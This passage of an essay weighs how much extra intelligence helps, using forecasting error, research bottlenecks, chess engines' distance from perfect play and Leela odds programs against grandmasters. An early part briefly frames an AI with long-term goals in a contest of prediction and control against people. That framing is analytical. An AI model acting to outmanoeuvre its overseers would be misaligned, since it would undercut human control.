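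They therefore compare an AI that has long-term goals with people who use AI tools, rather than with people working alone. They note that in chess, teams of people and engines beat engines alone in the 1990s and 2000s, but they know of no major tournament for such teams since the release of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They presume that the human partner had become unnecessary. Grace suggests that partnerships might last longer in other fields because, although using a separate tool is slower than using a built-in ability, the delay hardly matters for a single large decision.

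A reader commenting on Barak and Edelman's essay objected that its conclusion is wrong if even one elaborate strategy works for an AI. The essay's argument makes such a success less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Someone who can act on a system may also not need to predict it far ahead. Gwern quotes a saying that the physicist Freeman Dyson attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." When a person balances a broom, for example, its lean might double every half-second if left uncorrected. Over a minute, the lean would in theory double 120 times, so predicting the fall that far ahead is hopeless. But if the person corrects it every quarter-second, the lean grows by only 41% between corrections, and they need to predict only a quarter of a second ahead.

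An agent can also simplify its surroundings. Warehouse robots may be worse at finding their way than human workers, but they locate themselves using lines or barcodes on the floor. Similarly, an AI system might choose plans that remove uncertainty, or revise its plans so often that distant events matter little.

Control has limits too. Dyson was summarising a lecture about the weather, which people still predict much better than they control. *From AGI to ASI* lists limits on control as well as prediction, since both depend on imperfect measurements. People with AI advisers can also keep revising their plans. In a contest with an AI that has long-term goals, the advantage may then go to whichever side reacts faster and has more power to act, even if neither can predict far ahead.

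### Errors that no skill can remove

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that few real-world tasks resemble chess, where human limitations leave machines a lot of room to do better. In many other tasks, they argue, much of the error is irreducible and trained people are already close to the limit. For example, they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and have simple tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

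Irreducible error has an exact form in forecasting. Suppose that, given everything a forecaster could know, an event has probability p, but the forecaster says q. One common score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and the average is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Skill can eliminate the error in a forecaster's estimate of an event's probability, but not the randomness of the event itself. If the true probability is 70%, a forecaster who says 50% has an average Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. One who says 60% averages 0.22, and a perfect forecaster, who says 70%, averages 0.21. Moving from 50% to 60% therefore achieves three quarters of the possible improvement.

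The remaining hundredth can still be valuable. Suppose a betting market sells a contract for 60 cents that pays a dollar if an event happens. Someone who knows the chance is 70% expects to make 10 cents on each contract, a return of about 17%. If they could find many such bets, they would have a large advantage over people whose forecasts scored almost as well.

New information can also lower the limit. Suppose it shows that half of the events that seemed 70% likely were 90% likely and the other half 50%. The best possible average score then falls from 0.21 to 0.17. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction therefore depends on how well people use the information they have and on how much more an AI could obtain.

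Heylighen, who cites their argument, doubts that enough reliable information exists in many fields. Crime statistics can show roughly where and when crime is likely, but no system can predict which person will commit which crime at which moment, because the necessary data about people's feelings and circumstances aren't available. This is a good reason to expect a limit on such predictions, but it doesn't show how close today's best forecasters are to that limit.

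The obstacle to persuasion is the other person's resistance, not chance. Barak and Edelman compare persuading someone to getting a dog to give up a bone, where being far more intelligent than the dog helps surprisingly little. But a person who can't talk a dog out of a bone may be able to get it by offering steak, so the limit on persuasion depends partly on what the persuader can offer. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that evidence has already contradicted, or soon will contradict, their predictions about forecasting and persuasion.

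### Marginal returns to intelligence

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects the effects of superhuman intelligence to be a "messy admixture" of two extremes that varies by task and field. He rejects the idea that it would transform the world almost instantly. He also finds it implausible that limited data and social obstacles would make it nearly useless, since he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very smart people could help solve much faster.

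His approach comes from economics, where the marginal return to something is the extra output from one more unit of it when everything else stays the same. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes, where hiring more pilots helps little. He suggests asking what would be in short supply if intelligence were plentiful.

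*Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an unofficial online simulator based on the essay, lists five factors: the time experiments take, missing data, the complexity of some systems, constraints that come from people, and the laws of physics. Amodei also accepts much of the argument from unpredictability. According to Arena Magazine's *life liberty and superintelligence*, he doubts that AI could predict many complex natural phenomena much better than people can today.

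A bottleneck limits the gains from faster thinking. If a ten-month project consists of six months of thinking and four of experiments, thinking ten times faster cuts the total to 4.6 months. Even infinitely fast thinking could save only another 0.6 months. But better thinking might also reduce the number of experiments needed, and halving that number would lower the minimum from four months to two.

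Luuk (2026) models this kind of bottleneck in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. A researcher repeatedly picks a hypothesis to test. With probability β, which stands for intelligence, they pick the best one available. Otherwise they pick at random, and a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive. The chance of picking a productive one is therefore β + (1 − β)r.

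A researcher with β = 0.9 makes progress only 1.7 times as fast as one with β = 0.1 if half of the hypotheses are productive. If one in a hundred is productive, the ratio rises to 8.3. It cannot exceed 9 (0.9/0.1), however rare productive hypotheses become. In Luuk's simulations, delays while researchers waited for permission reduced the advantage further, in one digital setting from 8.6 to 2.8.

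The ceiling of 9 follows from the values Luuk chose for the two researchers. If people are much worse at picking hypotheses than a β of 0.1 implies, the ceiling is much higher, and the model doesn't measure how good people are. Its result about time is more informative. Even a researcher who always picked the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time in a simulated physical field, compared with 9.4 in a digital one, mainly because each physical test took 100 times as long. Luuk assumes that intelligence can't shorten the tests, but a better researcher might find quicker ones, for instance by replacing some laboratory work with a reliable computer simulation.

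## Chess: how close play is to perfect, and what the remaining gap is worth

Grace did not know whether perfect chess is far above any chess yet played. Nobody can compute the value of most chess positions, so researchers estimate how close play is to perfect from indirect evidence. That evidence suggests that strong engines, given enough time and a normal starting position, may hardly ever make a mistake that changes the result. The best human players make only small errors on an average move, but those errors are enough to lose nearly every game against such an engine.

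### Measuring play by its average error

The computer scientist Kenneth Regan judges players by their moves instead of their results. A professional may play only 50 games a year, but at about 30 important decisions per game, those games provide 1,500 moves to examine. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, scored the possible moves in each position with Rybka 3, a leading engine of the time. Engine scores are measured in pawns, so 1.00 means an advantage worth about one extra pawn. A move's error is the difference between its score and the score of the engine's best move.

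People distinguish less sharply between good and bad moves when one side is well ahead, so Regan scales down errors in such positions. Falling from a level position to one pawn behind counts as an error of 0.69 (ln 2), while falling from two pawns ahead to one counts as 0.41 (ln 3 − ln 2). He leaves out the first eight moves of each game, repeated positions, and positions where one side is more than three pawns ahead.

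Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, had developed a model of how fallible players choose. If players pick the best move with probability p₀, they pick a move that is worse by δ with probability

p = p₀^(1/y), where y = e^(−(δ/s)^c).

The number s measures how well players notice small differences between moves, and c measures how consistently they avoid bad ones. Regan finds both by fitting the model to games between players of similar rating. Suppose a position has only two moves, and their adjusted values differ by half a pawn. With Regan's values for s and c, players rated 2700 choose the better move about 86% of the time, and players rated 2200 choose it about 80% of the time. The difference on each move is modest, but the Elo formula gives the 2700 player an expected score of 0.95 per game against the 2200 player.

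Regan compared the groups by calculating the average error each would make on the same positions, taken from world championship events. The last column shows his figures multiplied by 40 moves.

| Elo rating | Average error per move (pawns) | Total over 40 moves (pawns) |
|---|---|---|
| 2200 | 0.088 | 3.5 |
| 2300 | 0.084 | 3.4 |
| 2400 | 0.075 | 3.0 |
| 2500 | 0.069 | 2.8 |
| 2600 | 0.062 | 2.5 |
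| 2700 | 0.057 | 2.3 |

A straight line fits these numbers well:

rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average error.

For a player rated 2850, about the level of the world's best, the average error is (3571 − 2850) / 15,413, or 0.047 pawns per move, which is about 1.9 pawns over 40 moves. An equally strong opponent loses about as much, so the errors roughly cancel out, but a perfect opponent would make no errors to offset the player's.

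The method also works for games played before Elo ratings existed. Regan rates play at a four-player tournament in St Petersburg in 1896 at 2390, and play at the strongest tournaments from 1996 to early 2012 at 2742. By his formula, the average error fell by about 30%, from 0.077 to 0.054 pawns, so the best players became more accurate but were still short of perfect play.

An error in this sense doesn't always worsen the result a position allows. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) point out in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* that an engine may prefer one move to another even though both lead to the same result. A player could make small errors that add up to two pawns and still be able to draw, or could lose the game with a single error.

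### What rating would a perfect player have?

A player who made no errors would be rated 3571 by Regan's formula. Regan concluded that perfect play is rated under 3600, "at least from the vantage of" the chess engine Rybka 3 searching to its reported depth of 13. He found this reasonable because a player rated 2800, such as the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, might draw one game in fifty against any opponent. Losing the other 49 would give that player an expected score of 0.01 per game, which corresponds to a rating gap of 798 points and would put the opponent at 3598.

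But nobody has measured how often Kramnik would draw against a perfect player, because there is no perfect player to test him against. If he could draw only one game in 500, the same calculation would put the rating ceiling at 4000. One draw in 5,000 would put it at 4400.

The figure of 3571 also depends heavily on the engine. Regan and Haworth estimated that Rybka 3 at this setting played at a level of only about 2650 to 2700. Someone who copied the engine's first choice on every move would make no errors by this measure and be rated 3571, but would play no better than a strong grandmaster. A player who found a better move than the engine's would get a worse score for it. The formula is also a line fitted to players rated between 2200 and 2700, so 3571 is almost 900 points beyond the data.

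Newer engines have not removed the problem. *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), a set of notes from Regan's seminar at the University at Buffalo, gives several more recent estimates of the rating for perfect play, including 3193 from a straight line fitted to games from late 2024 and about 3500 from a curve fitted to games from January 2025. The notes warn against relying on any figure above 3100 from these data, because the engine setting used for the analysis has a strength of only about 3100 to 3200. The estimate of 3193 may therefore reflect the limits of the measuring engine more than the limits of chess.

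Stockfish's rating of 3700 is already higher than two of these estimates of perfect play, 3193 and 3571. Engines and people mostly play in separate groups, so their ratings aren't exactly comparable, but Stockfish's rating is another reason not to treat 3571 as a ceiling.

The seminar notes give a separate argument based on the engines themselves. They define a "top-class" player as one who would score at least 25% against every possible opponent, for example by drawing half of the games and losing the rest. Regan thinks it plausible that the best engines already meet this standard at long time limits, provided they vary their moves enough that an opponent can't prepare for them. An expected score of 25% corresponds to a gap of 191 rating points, so if Stockfish 17 is top-class, no player can be rated more than about 200 points above it. That puts the limit in the 3800s.

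Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, estimates a higher limit of about 4000. He argues that chess is a draw with best play, so a sufficiently strong player can always get a draw, however strong the opponent. This is a good argument that a limit exists, but it doesn't show where the limit is. Friedel, a co-founder of the chess company ChessBase, gives no calculation for 4000, and much of his article is answers from ChatGPT.

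In *Perfect play*, a discussion on a forum for chess programmers, members tried to calculate the rating of a perfect player. Evenly matched engines draw more often as they get stronger, and one member extended this trend to the point where every game is a draw, which gave a rating of about 4400. Another, Kai Laskos, got 4450 by adding up the shrinking gains from better play, and thought the true figure was between 3800 and 5000. Tsvetkov bet on a rating far above 6000. He noted that the champions José Raúl Capablanca and Bobby Fischer had each claimed chess was solved, and that stronger players and engines had kept appearing.

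### Draws and the limits of the game

If chess is a draw with best play, games between nearly perfect players should almost always end in draws. Top human play has moved in that direction. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that 75% of the games in the 1886 world championship match had a winner, compared with less than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches. The article attributes the change to modern players making far fewer mistakes.

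Ordinary wins are even rarer in top correspondence chess, where players may use engines and can spend days or weeks on a move. Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship final, which ended in 2022, with two wins and 14 draws. One win came from an opponent's clerical error, and the other was against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. The Spectator counts only one ordinary win in the other 120 games.

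The next final had no ordinary wins. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws and 10 wins, all 10 of which resulted from the death of one player. The ten players who benefited shared the title. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026) reports that 54% of the games in the 34th final, which has 15 players, had finished by August 2026. All of these games, about 57, were draws. Together, the three finals produced one ordinary win in roughly 300 games.

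This was not always so. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, recalls that Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with 12 more wins than losses. When Edwards checked his old correspondence games with modern engines, he found serious errors in almost all of them. As recently as 2017, he prepared winning ideas that engines missed, but he found this much harder once players had neural-network engines.

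Like Tinsley's few losses at checkers, these results may hide mistakes that no opponent punished, especially when both players rely on similar engines and may overlook the same moves. A future engine could find mistakes in today's draws, as today's engines found them in Edwards's old games. But those older events also produced plenty of wins, so players could see at the time that mistakes were common. Roughly 300 games with one ordinary win are much better evidence that engine-assisted players have become hard to beat, whatever the opponent.

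Organisers now have to create opportunities to win, so the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) starts games from risky, unbalanced openings that the engines don't choose. Even so, *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) reports that 47% of the games in that season's final, between Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, were draws. Because a win may come from the opening rather than from better play, the engines play each opening twice, swapping colours. If White wins both games, the engines are level. An engine gains only if it wins one game and at least draws the other.

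Correspondence organisers face the same difficulty. ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* describes a tournament testing a tiebreaker that gives different kinds of draws different values. In the forum discussion *ICCF tries to value draws*, started by Uski, a contributor mentions another event that uses openings like those in TCEC, and says every game would otherwise be a draw.

### More computing and the limits of Elo

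If chess has a ceiling, the nearly straight rise in engines' ratings on the Princeton graph can't continue forever. The gains from each doubling of computing power must eventually shrink.

The size of the remaining gap depends on how quickly the gain from each doubling shrinks. If the next doubling adds 60 points and each later one adds 90% as much as the one before, the total gain can never exceed 60 / (1 − 0.9), or 600 points. At 80% the limit is 300 points, and at 95% it is 1,200. Small errors in measuring the rate of decline therefore produce very different estimates of how strong perfect play is.

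The gains may already be small when engines have plenty of time. In the US Chess forum discussion *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, Alex Relyea wrote that engines aren't much better after ten hours than after ten minutes. That is almost six doublings of thinking time, which would add about 350 points if each doubling added 60. Relyea gave no measurements, so the remark is weak evidence.

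Even accurate measurements of Elo gains would not show how far an engine is from perfect play, because the Elo gap between two engines depends on the starting positions as well as on the engines. Suppose a new version of an engine wins 60% of its decisive games against the old one. If they never draw, its expected score is 0.60, which is worth 70 Elo points. If half of their games are draws, the same advantage is worth 35 points, and if 90% are draws, it is worth only 7. Unbalanced openings reduce the number of draws, so they can widen the measured Elo gap between the same two engines.

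A perfect player doesn't have one fixed rating. One perfect player might choose at random among moves that preserve a draw and never give an engine rated 3700 a difficult problem. If they draw every game, the perfect player's rating against that engine is also 3700. Another perfect player, who steers towards positions the engine handles badly, might win half of the games and draw the rest. That would be an expected score of 0.75 and a rating of about 3890, almost 200 points higher than the first player's.

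Rating organisations don't all use the same scale. Gray (2021), in *Alteration to Appendix 1*, quotes a rule of the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) that replaces 400 with 640 in the formula for expected score. A 400-point lead then gives an expected score of 0.81 instead of 0.91. A claim that someone is "700 points from perfection" is therefore incomplete without the scale, opponents and starting positions it refers to.

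### Checking engines against solved endgames

According to slides from the University of Alberta (2024), nobody can estimate how close chess engines are to perfect play, except in endgames that computers have solved. In those endgames, researchers can measure mistakes exactly by checking each move against a tablebase, a database that lists the exact value of every position.

In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, on about 20.6 million four-piece positions, counting kings. They compared an early, weak version of its neural network with a strong one. Each version chose moves first without search, then with a short search of 400 simulations to explore possible continuations. Their counts give the following rates.

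| Network | Mistakes per million positions, no search | Mistakes per million positions, short search |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100,000 | 8,300 |
| Strong | 2,300 | 35 |

The strong network with a short search made about one mistake in 29,000 positions, and none in positions with three pieces. Training and search both greatly reduced mistakes, and longer searches usually reduced them further. In one position, though, the network ranked a winning move first, but searches of up to 1,600 simulations led the engine to choose a move that only drew. It settled on the winning move after about 2,700 simulations.

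These rates don't apply to whole games, because positions with three or four pieces are much simpler than those in an ordinary middlegame. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) extended the comparison to some positions with five pieces. Without search, both engines' networks made mistakes in 1% to 2% of positions overall. Stockfish's network failed in 7.5% of drawn positions where a bishop and knight faced a pawn. In another endgame, most of its mistakes came when the opponent's last pawn was under attack, where human players would usually capture it. Both engines made far fewer mistakes with a short search, which the researchers tried on four sets of positions.

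Search can also fail when the right move looks bad at first. In *Chess AI* (2021), Leela Chess Zero examined 60 million positions in a composed puzzle without finding a forced checkmate. It spent 92.5% of its search on one wrong move and 7.4% on the right one. After the researchers played the right first move for it, the engine found the checkmate within 5.5 million positions. Puzzles like this are deliberately difficult, so they are weak evidence of how often engines make mistakes in normal games, but they show that an engine far stronger than any person can still miss a win.

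Anderson and colleagues applied the exact test to people, using positions with up to six pieces from about 200 million online games, mostly between amateurs, and about one million games between top players. Even the world's best players made mistakes in these positions. The difficulty of the position predicted mistakes better than the player's rating or the time left on the clock. An average error rate therefore doesn't show how much more often players err in hard positions, which a strong opponent can try to reach.

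### Why a small gap still decides games

Even a small average error can leave room for much better results. The top player in the earlier example had an average error of 0.047 pawns per move. A player rated 700 points below an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(700/400)), or about 0.02. Over 100 games, the weaker player can expect fewer than two points, perhaps from three or four draws and no wins. If perfect play is rated 4000, a player rated 2850 would draw only about one game in 375 against it.

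The gap between the best human players and perfect play is small when measured by average error but large when measured by results. The best players' average error is a little over half that of players rated 2200, and less than a twentieth of a pawn per move. But they score close to zero against a perfect opponent, so almost all the possible improvement in results remains. Citing only one of these measures can therefore make human play look either nearly perfect or hopeless.

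The invented 40-move game from earlier can model how the two are connected. If one player is now perfect, the other draws only by getting all 40 moves right.

| Moves without a losing mistake | Games drawn | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 4% | 0.02 |
| 95% | 13% | 0.06 |
| 98% | 45% | 0.22 |
| 99% | 67% | 0.33 |
| 99.9% | 96% | 0.48 |
| 99.99% | 99.6% | 0.498 |

In this model, a player who avoids losing mistakes on 92% of moves has an expected score of 0.02, about the same as a player rated 700 points below the opponent. Improving to 99% raises the expected score to 0.33, while going from 99.9% to 100% adds only 0.02. The model is too simple to measure real players, since the chance of a mistake varies from move to move, but it shows that the returns to greater accuracy can rise steeply before they diminish.

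Engine-assisted correspondence players seem to be near the bottom of the table, where further improvement hardly affects the result. People playing without an engine seem to be near the top. The claim that near-perfect play makes the remaining gap unimportant is therefore plausible for a person with an engine, but wrong for the same person without one.

Games at odds test more directly how large a disadvantage an engine can overcome, which its success from an equal start doesn't show. A small difference in skill between two engines can matter in positions close to the boundary between a draw and a win, even if both almost never make a losing mistake from the normal starting position. TCEC's unbalanced openings start the engines in such positions.

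## Handicap games: how much material skill can outweigh

A stronger chess player can give odds, or a handicap, usually by starting without one of their own pieces. Odds put skill and resources on the same scale. If someone with an extra queen scores exactly half against an engine, then the engine's greater skill is worth one queen against that person under those conditions. This value depends heavily on conditions such as the time allowed. Within about two years, the developers of one family of programs greatly increased the odds that a machine can give strong players in fast games, but players with more time can still offset much of that gain.

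### An amateur against Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes his games against Stockfish 14 at the highest level available on the chess website Lichess. He estimates his own rating at about 1100 and the engine's at 3549. By the Elo formula, he has about one chance in 1.3 million of winning from an equal start. He then removed pieces from Stockfish's side.

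| Stockfish plays without | Games | titotal's results | Equivalent rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | A few | Lost all | – |
| A rook | About 50 | 1 win | 2750 |
| Two bishops | 4 described | 2 wins, 2 losses | 3549 |
| A queen | 10 | 1 loss | 3900 |

The last column is his estimate of the rating a player would need to do equally well from an equal start. By that measure, the extra queen was worth about 2,800 rating points to him. The figures are rough, especially for the two bishops, because someone who wins only a quarter of their games will still win two out of four about one time in five.

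His method was to avoid large mistakes and exchange pieces whenever he could. In the usual count, a queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. At queen odds, he started with 39 points against 30, or 30% more. If both sides lose all their bishops and knights, the count is 27 against 18, or 50% more, and the engine has fewer pieces left to set traps with. An extra rook helped much less because rooks start in the corners and usually join the game late. By the time his extra rook came into play, Stockfish had often won back most of the difference.

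The value of a piece also depends on the skill of the player who has it. titotal quotes an estimate by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master (the title below grandmaster), about 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. Children lose pieces so often that an extra one makes little difference. As a child, titotal often lost to his father even when his father started without a queen.

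He concludes that there is always some imbalance of resources that no amount of intelligence can overcome. This is certainly true in chess, since nobody can win with only a king. The location of the boundary for this player and this engine is more informative, though it could be different with another engine.

### Why perfect play is no guide in a lost position

Stockfish chooses its moves assuming that the opponent will make the best replies. That works well from an equal position but poorly from a lost one. Every move from a lost position leads to another lost position, so none counts as a mistake. A perfect player who starts without a queen could therefore choose any legal move, including one that allows immediate checkmate.

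In practice Stockfish does better than that, because it looks for the move that leaves it with the smallest disadvantage, but it still measures that disadvantage against the best replies. Suppose it can either exchange rooks or retreat to a square where perfect play would leave it another half a pawn worse off. It may exchange rooks, even though the retreat would give an amateur many more chances to go wrong. titotal suspected this, and suggested that a grandmaster might do better than the engine when giving odds, by choosing traps that would work on him.

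Unfamiliar positions are another possible cause of weak play. Engines' neural networks mostly learn from games in which both sides start with all their pieces. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), a post by the developers of Leela Chess Zero, reports that the engine's ordinary networks played much worse as more pieces were missing. Missing bishops caused particular trouble, because the network seemed to evaluate positions as if the bishops were still there and neglected the pawn weaknesses that their absence created.

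titotal's experiment therefore measured what an extra queen is worth against an engine designed for a different task. It did not measure the largest handicap that a machine can give.

### Programs built to give odds

The Leela odds programs began with a setting called contempt, which makes the engine treat its opponent as weaker than itself. With this setting, they troubled many strong players online but not the best. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara beat the program 7 to 3 in a ten-game match at knight odds. *GM David Navara* (Sadler, 2024) describes how he prepared by playing through more than 250 of the program's games. He decided to keep his king safe, exchange queens when possible, keep positions simple, avoid lasting weaknesses and watch the clock.

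The developers then trained networks for particular handicaps. In the forum discussion *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* (Kaufman), the developer Kolby McGowan explains that one network starts without a piece and plays against another that imitates human players, and the two never swap sides. The odds network therefore learns how to play with the handicap and how people are likely to respond. Training starts from a strong existing network and uses between 100,000 and 500,000 games.

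The last major change was to the search. Leela explores possible continuations by adding positions to a tree one at a time, focusing more on moves that have worked well so far for each player. As the search continues, it gets better at finding the opponent's way out of each trap, so it gives lower and lower ratings to traps that would catch a person.

Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, keeps the imagined opponent fallible. After the search has visited one of the opponent's positions N times, it stops improving the opponent's choice. From then on it selects each reply a with probability

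P(a) = n(a) / N,

where n(a) is the number of the first N visits that went to that reply. The search continues to improve the engine's own moves as usual.

Suppose a trap wins if the opponent makes a natural capture and loses if they find a quiet retreat. In the first ten visits, the search tries the capture seven times and the retreat three times. An ordinary search eventually finds that the retreat refutes the trap, and values the trap at about 0. The modified search values it at 0.7, so it prefers the trap to a safe move worth 0.2. That is a good decision if people make the capture 70% of the time, but if only 10% do, the trap is worth 0.1 and the safe move is better.

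Joshi compared the two searches at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Games won, ordinary search | Games won, search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the ordinary search, searching longer eventually made the program worse at giving odds, because it began to play as an engine would in a normal game, which is the wrong approach when starting without a queen. Longer searches did help with search-contempt, which changes how the program models its opponent. When both methods searched 20,000 positions, search-contempt won more than three times as many games. Joshi's comparison is better evidence than the matches of why the odds programs improved, because in the matches the developers had often changed the network, the search and the hardware together.

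A program that plays this way deliberately makes moves that a perfect opponent would punish. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* gives the examples of a knight that retreats to a worse square to avoid an exchange and of unusual pawn structures, where people have less experience. Avoiding exchanges also makes sense against opponents other than people. Kaufman, who tests the odds programs, says in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) that being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4 against anyone. titotal used the same arithmetic when playing with the extra material.

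### How far the exchange rate moved

The table gives some of the main results. In fast games, each player has a few minutes plus a few seconds per move. "Queen for knight" means Leela starts without its queen and the opponent without one knight.

| Date | Handicap | Opponent | Human player's time | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Knight | David Navara | 5 min + 3 s, later less | 3–7 |
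| By November 2024 | Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 min + 10 s | 15–3 |
| January 2025 | Knight | Joel Benjamin | 60 min + 30 s | 3.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Knight | Fabiano Caruana | 3 min + 2 s | 8.5–0.5 |
| From February 2025 | Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 44.5–14.5 |
| November 2025 | Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem | 90 min + 30 s | 22–9 |
| March 2026 | Queen for knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 min + 1 s | 14–20 |

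The specialised Leela network scored 83% in an unofficial match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, well above earlier results. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) compares this with three earlier knight-odds matches against grandmasters, in which the engine Komodo Dragon scored 33%, with 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses.

By 2025 the programs could start fast games without a rook and still beat almost anyone. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that the program scored 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses at rook odds against grandmasters in the world's top 50. That is a performance rating of 2909, the rating that would predict such a score against those opponents. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, lost a match at rook odds by 9.5 to 4.5, after losing one at knight odds by 14 to 2.

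The queen-for-knight challenge tested a still larger handicap. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), written by Kaufman, describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to outscore the program over 30 consecutive games. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so Kaufman gave players an extra second per move. Titled players then played more than 400 games at the slower speed before Xiong, a grandmaster rated above 2700 in fast games, won by 20 to 14. The next best result was 25 to 32. Xiong was the only winner partly because the challenge ended as soon as somebody won. But inviting one player after another until someone succeeds favours the humans, because each attempt is another chance for a lucky run.

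The developers have also published an approximate scale on which each point of material is worth about 70 Elo points. They value a rook at 4.6 points and a queen at 9, so going from rook odds to queen odds should add about 310 Elo points. Someone who scored 2% at rook odds would then score about 11% at queen odds. titotal's win rate rose from about 2% to about 90% with the same change. The comparison is loose because his samples were small and the developers' scale comes mostly from stronger players in fast games. Still, it suggests that extra material helps much less against a program that is good at playing without it.

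The program improved because its developers made it better at predicting and provoking human mistakes. More powerful hardware does not explain the improvement, since the program that lost to Navara ran on four graphics cards, while the one in Jerusalem ran up to 12 games at once on a single, newer card. Nor did the developers bring it much closer to perfect play, which does not help choose a move in these positions anyway. An estimate of how far engines are from perfect play, such as a ceiling of 3800 or 4000 Elo, therefore puts no limit on how large a handicap a machine could give people.

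This is some evidence that greater intelligence keeps bringing useful gains above the human level. A program that already won nearly every game from an equal start could still improve a lot, but the improvement showed only when the starting position was bad enough. However, the improvement came from specialised training rather than greater general ability, and people can follow much of the resulting strategy. Losing players are commonly advised to keep pieces on the board and complicate the position, and the program does this with far better calculation.

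Most of these figures come from the people who build or run the programs. The games are public on Lichess, so others can check the moves, but not how seriously each player took a casual online game. Some matches also had outside coverage. Sadler, a grandmaster, commentated on Navara's match, and VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, a Vietnamese news report, gives the same score for Benjamin's.

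### Thinking time and strong opponents

Two results from January 2025 show how much time matters. Joel Benjamin, a 60-year-old grandmaster rated 2473, narrowly beat the knight-odds program with two wins, one loss and five draws, playing with an hour per game plus 30 seconds per move. In the same week Fabiano Caruana, a far stronger player then ranked second in the world, managed only one draw in nine games against it with three minutes per game plus two seconds per move. Kaufman reports both results in the forum discussion *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025).

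At queen odds, who wins can depend on small differences in thinking time. Against players with Lichess ratings above 3000 in one-minute games, the queen-odds program won 338 games, drew 50 and lost 58, a score of 81%. Kaufman writes that the best players could score above 50% if they had either one extra second per move or two minutes at the start instead of one. He is 78 and says he generally loses to the program in fast games and beats it in slower ones.

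Whittington (2026), a chess programmer, objected in *Queen for Knight challenge* that very fast games prove nothing because people make simple oversights in them, and asked for games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman replied that few titled players would play long games for a small prize, and that cheating with an engine is harder to detect in them. He agreed that the programs would perform several hundred points lower in longer games, and that losing with an extra queen usually takes a fairly obvious blunder.

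The Jerusalem event partly answers this objection. Players had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move and prize money for wins and draws, while Leela moved at the speed of a fast game. At rook odds, Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. Its performance rating was 2321, a strong master's level but almost 600 points below its result against the top grandmasters in fast games. Kaufman usually estimates the difference between fast and slow play at about 500 points, so he suggests that thinking time helps even more in handicap games.

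The comparison is inexact because the two groups of opponents were very different. The Jerusalem players had an average rating of 2166, and many were teenagers who may have been stronger than their ratings showed. Against the nine titled players, Leela's performance rating was 2417. That figure reduces the difference from the fast games to about 490 points, which gives no sign of an additional effect from the handicap.

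Leela may also have lost points by accepting too many draws. Its model of human errors can be accurate in general but wrong about a particular opponent. The program plays as if its opponent were good enough to score half at the given odds, so it often allows a draw by repetition when the opening goes badly. Weaker players accept, although Leela would probably beat many of them if it played on.

The five human wins in Jerusalem came from simplifying into endgames where the extra material decided the result. In every win, the human scored at least 97% on Lichess' accuracy measure, which compares a player's moves with Stockfish's, while some players lost despite scoring above 90%. The measure exaggerates the contrast, since a game-losing mistake itself lowers a player's score. The scores still show that a handful of errors could cancel out the advantage of an extra rook.

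Kaufman estimates from these games that, in slow chess, a player would need a rating of about 2400 for an even match when given rook odds, and about 2600 when given knight odds. Extra material is worth more to players who have the skill and time to use it. The best human players are rated well above 2600, so they should win a slow match with an extra knight, even though a perfect opponent would beat them nearly every time from an equal position.

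The machine had much less time than the person in these slow matches. Benjamin's opponent typically spent one to one and a half seconds per move and did not yet have search-contempt. Joshi's results suggest that a newer version could benefit from more time, so the break-even ratings may rise further.

### Handicap stones in Go

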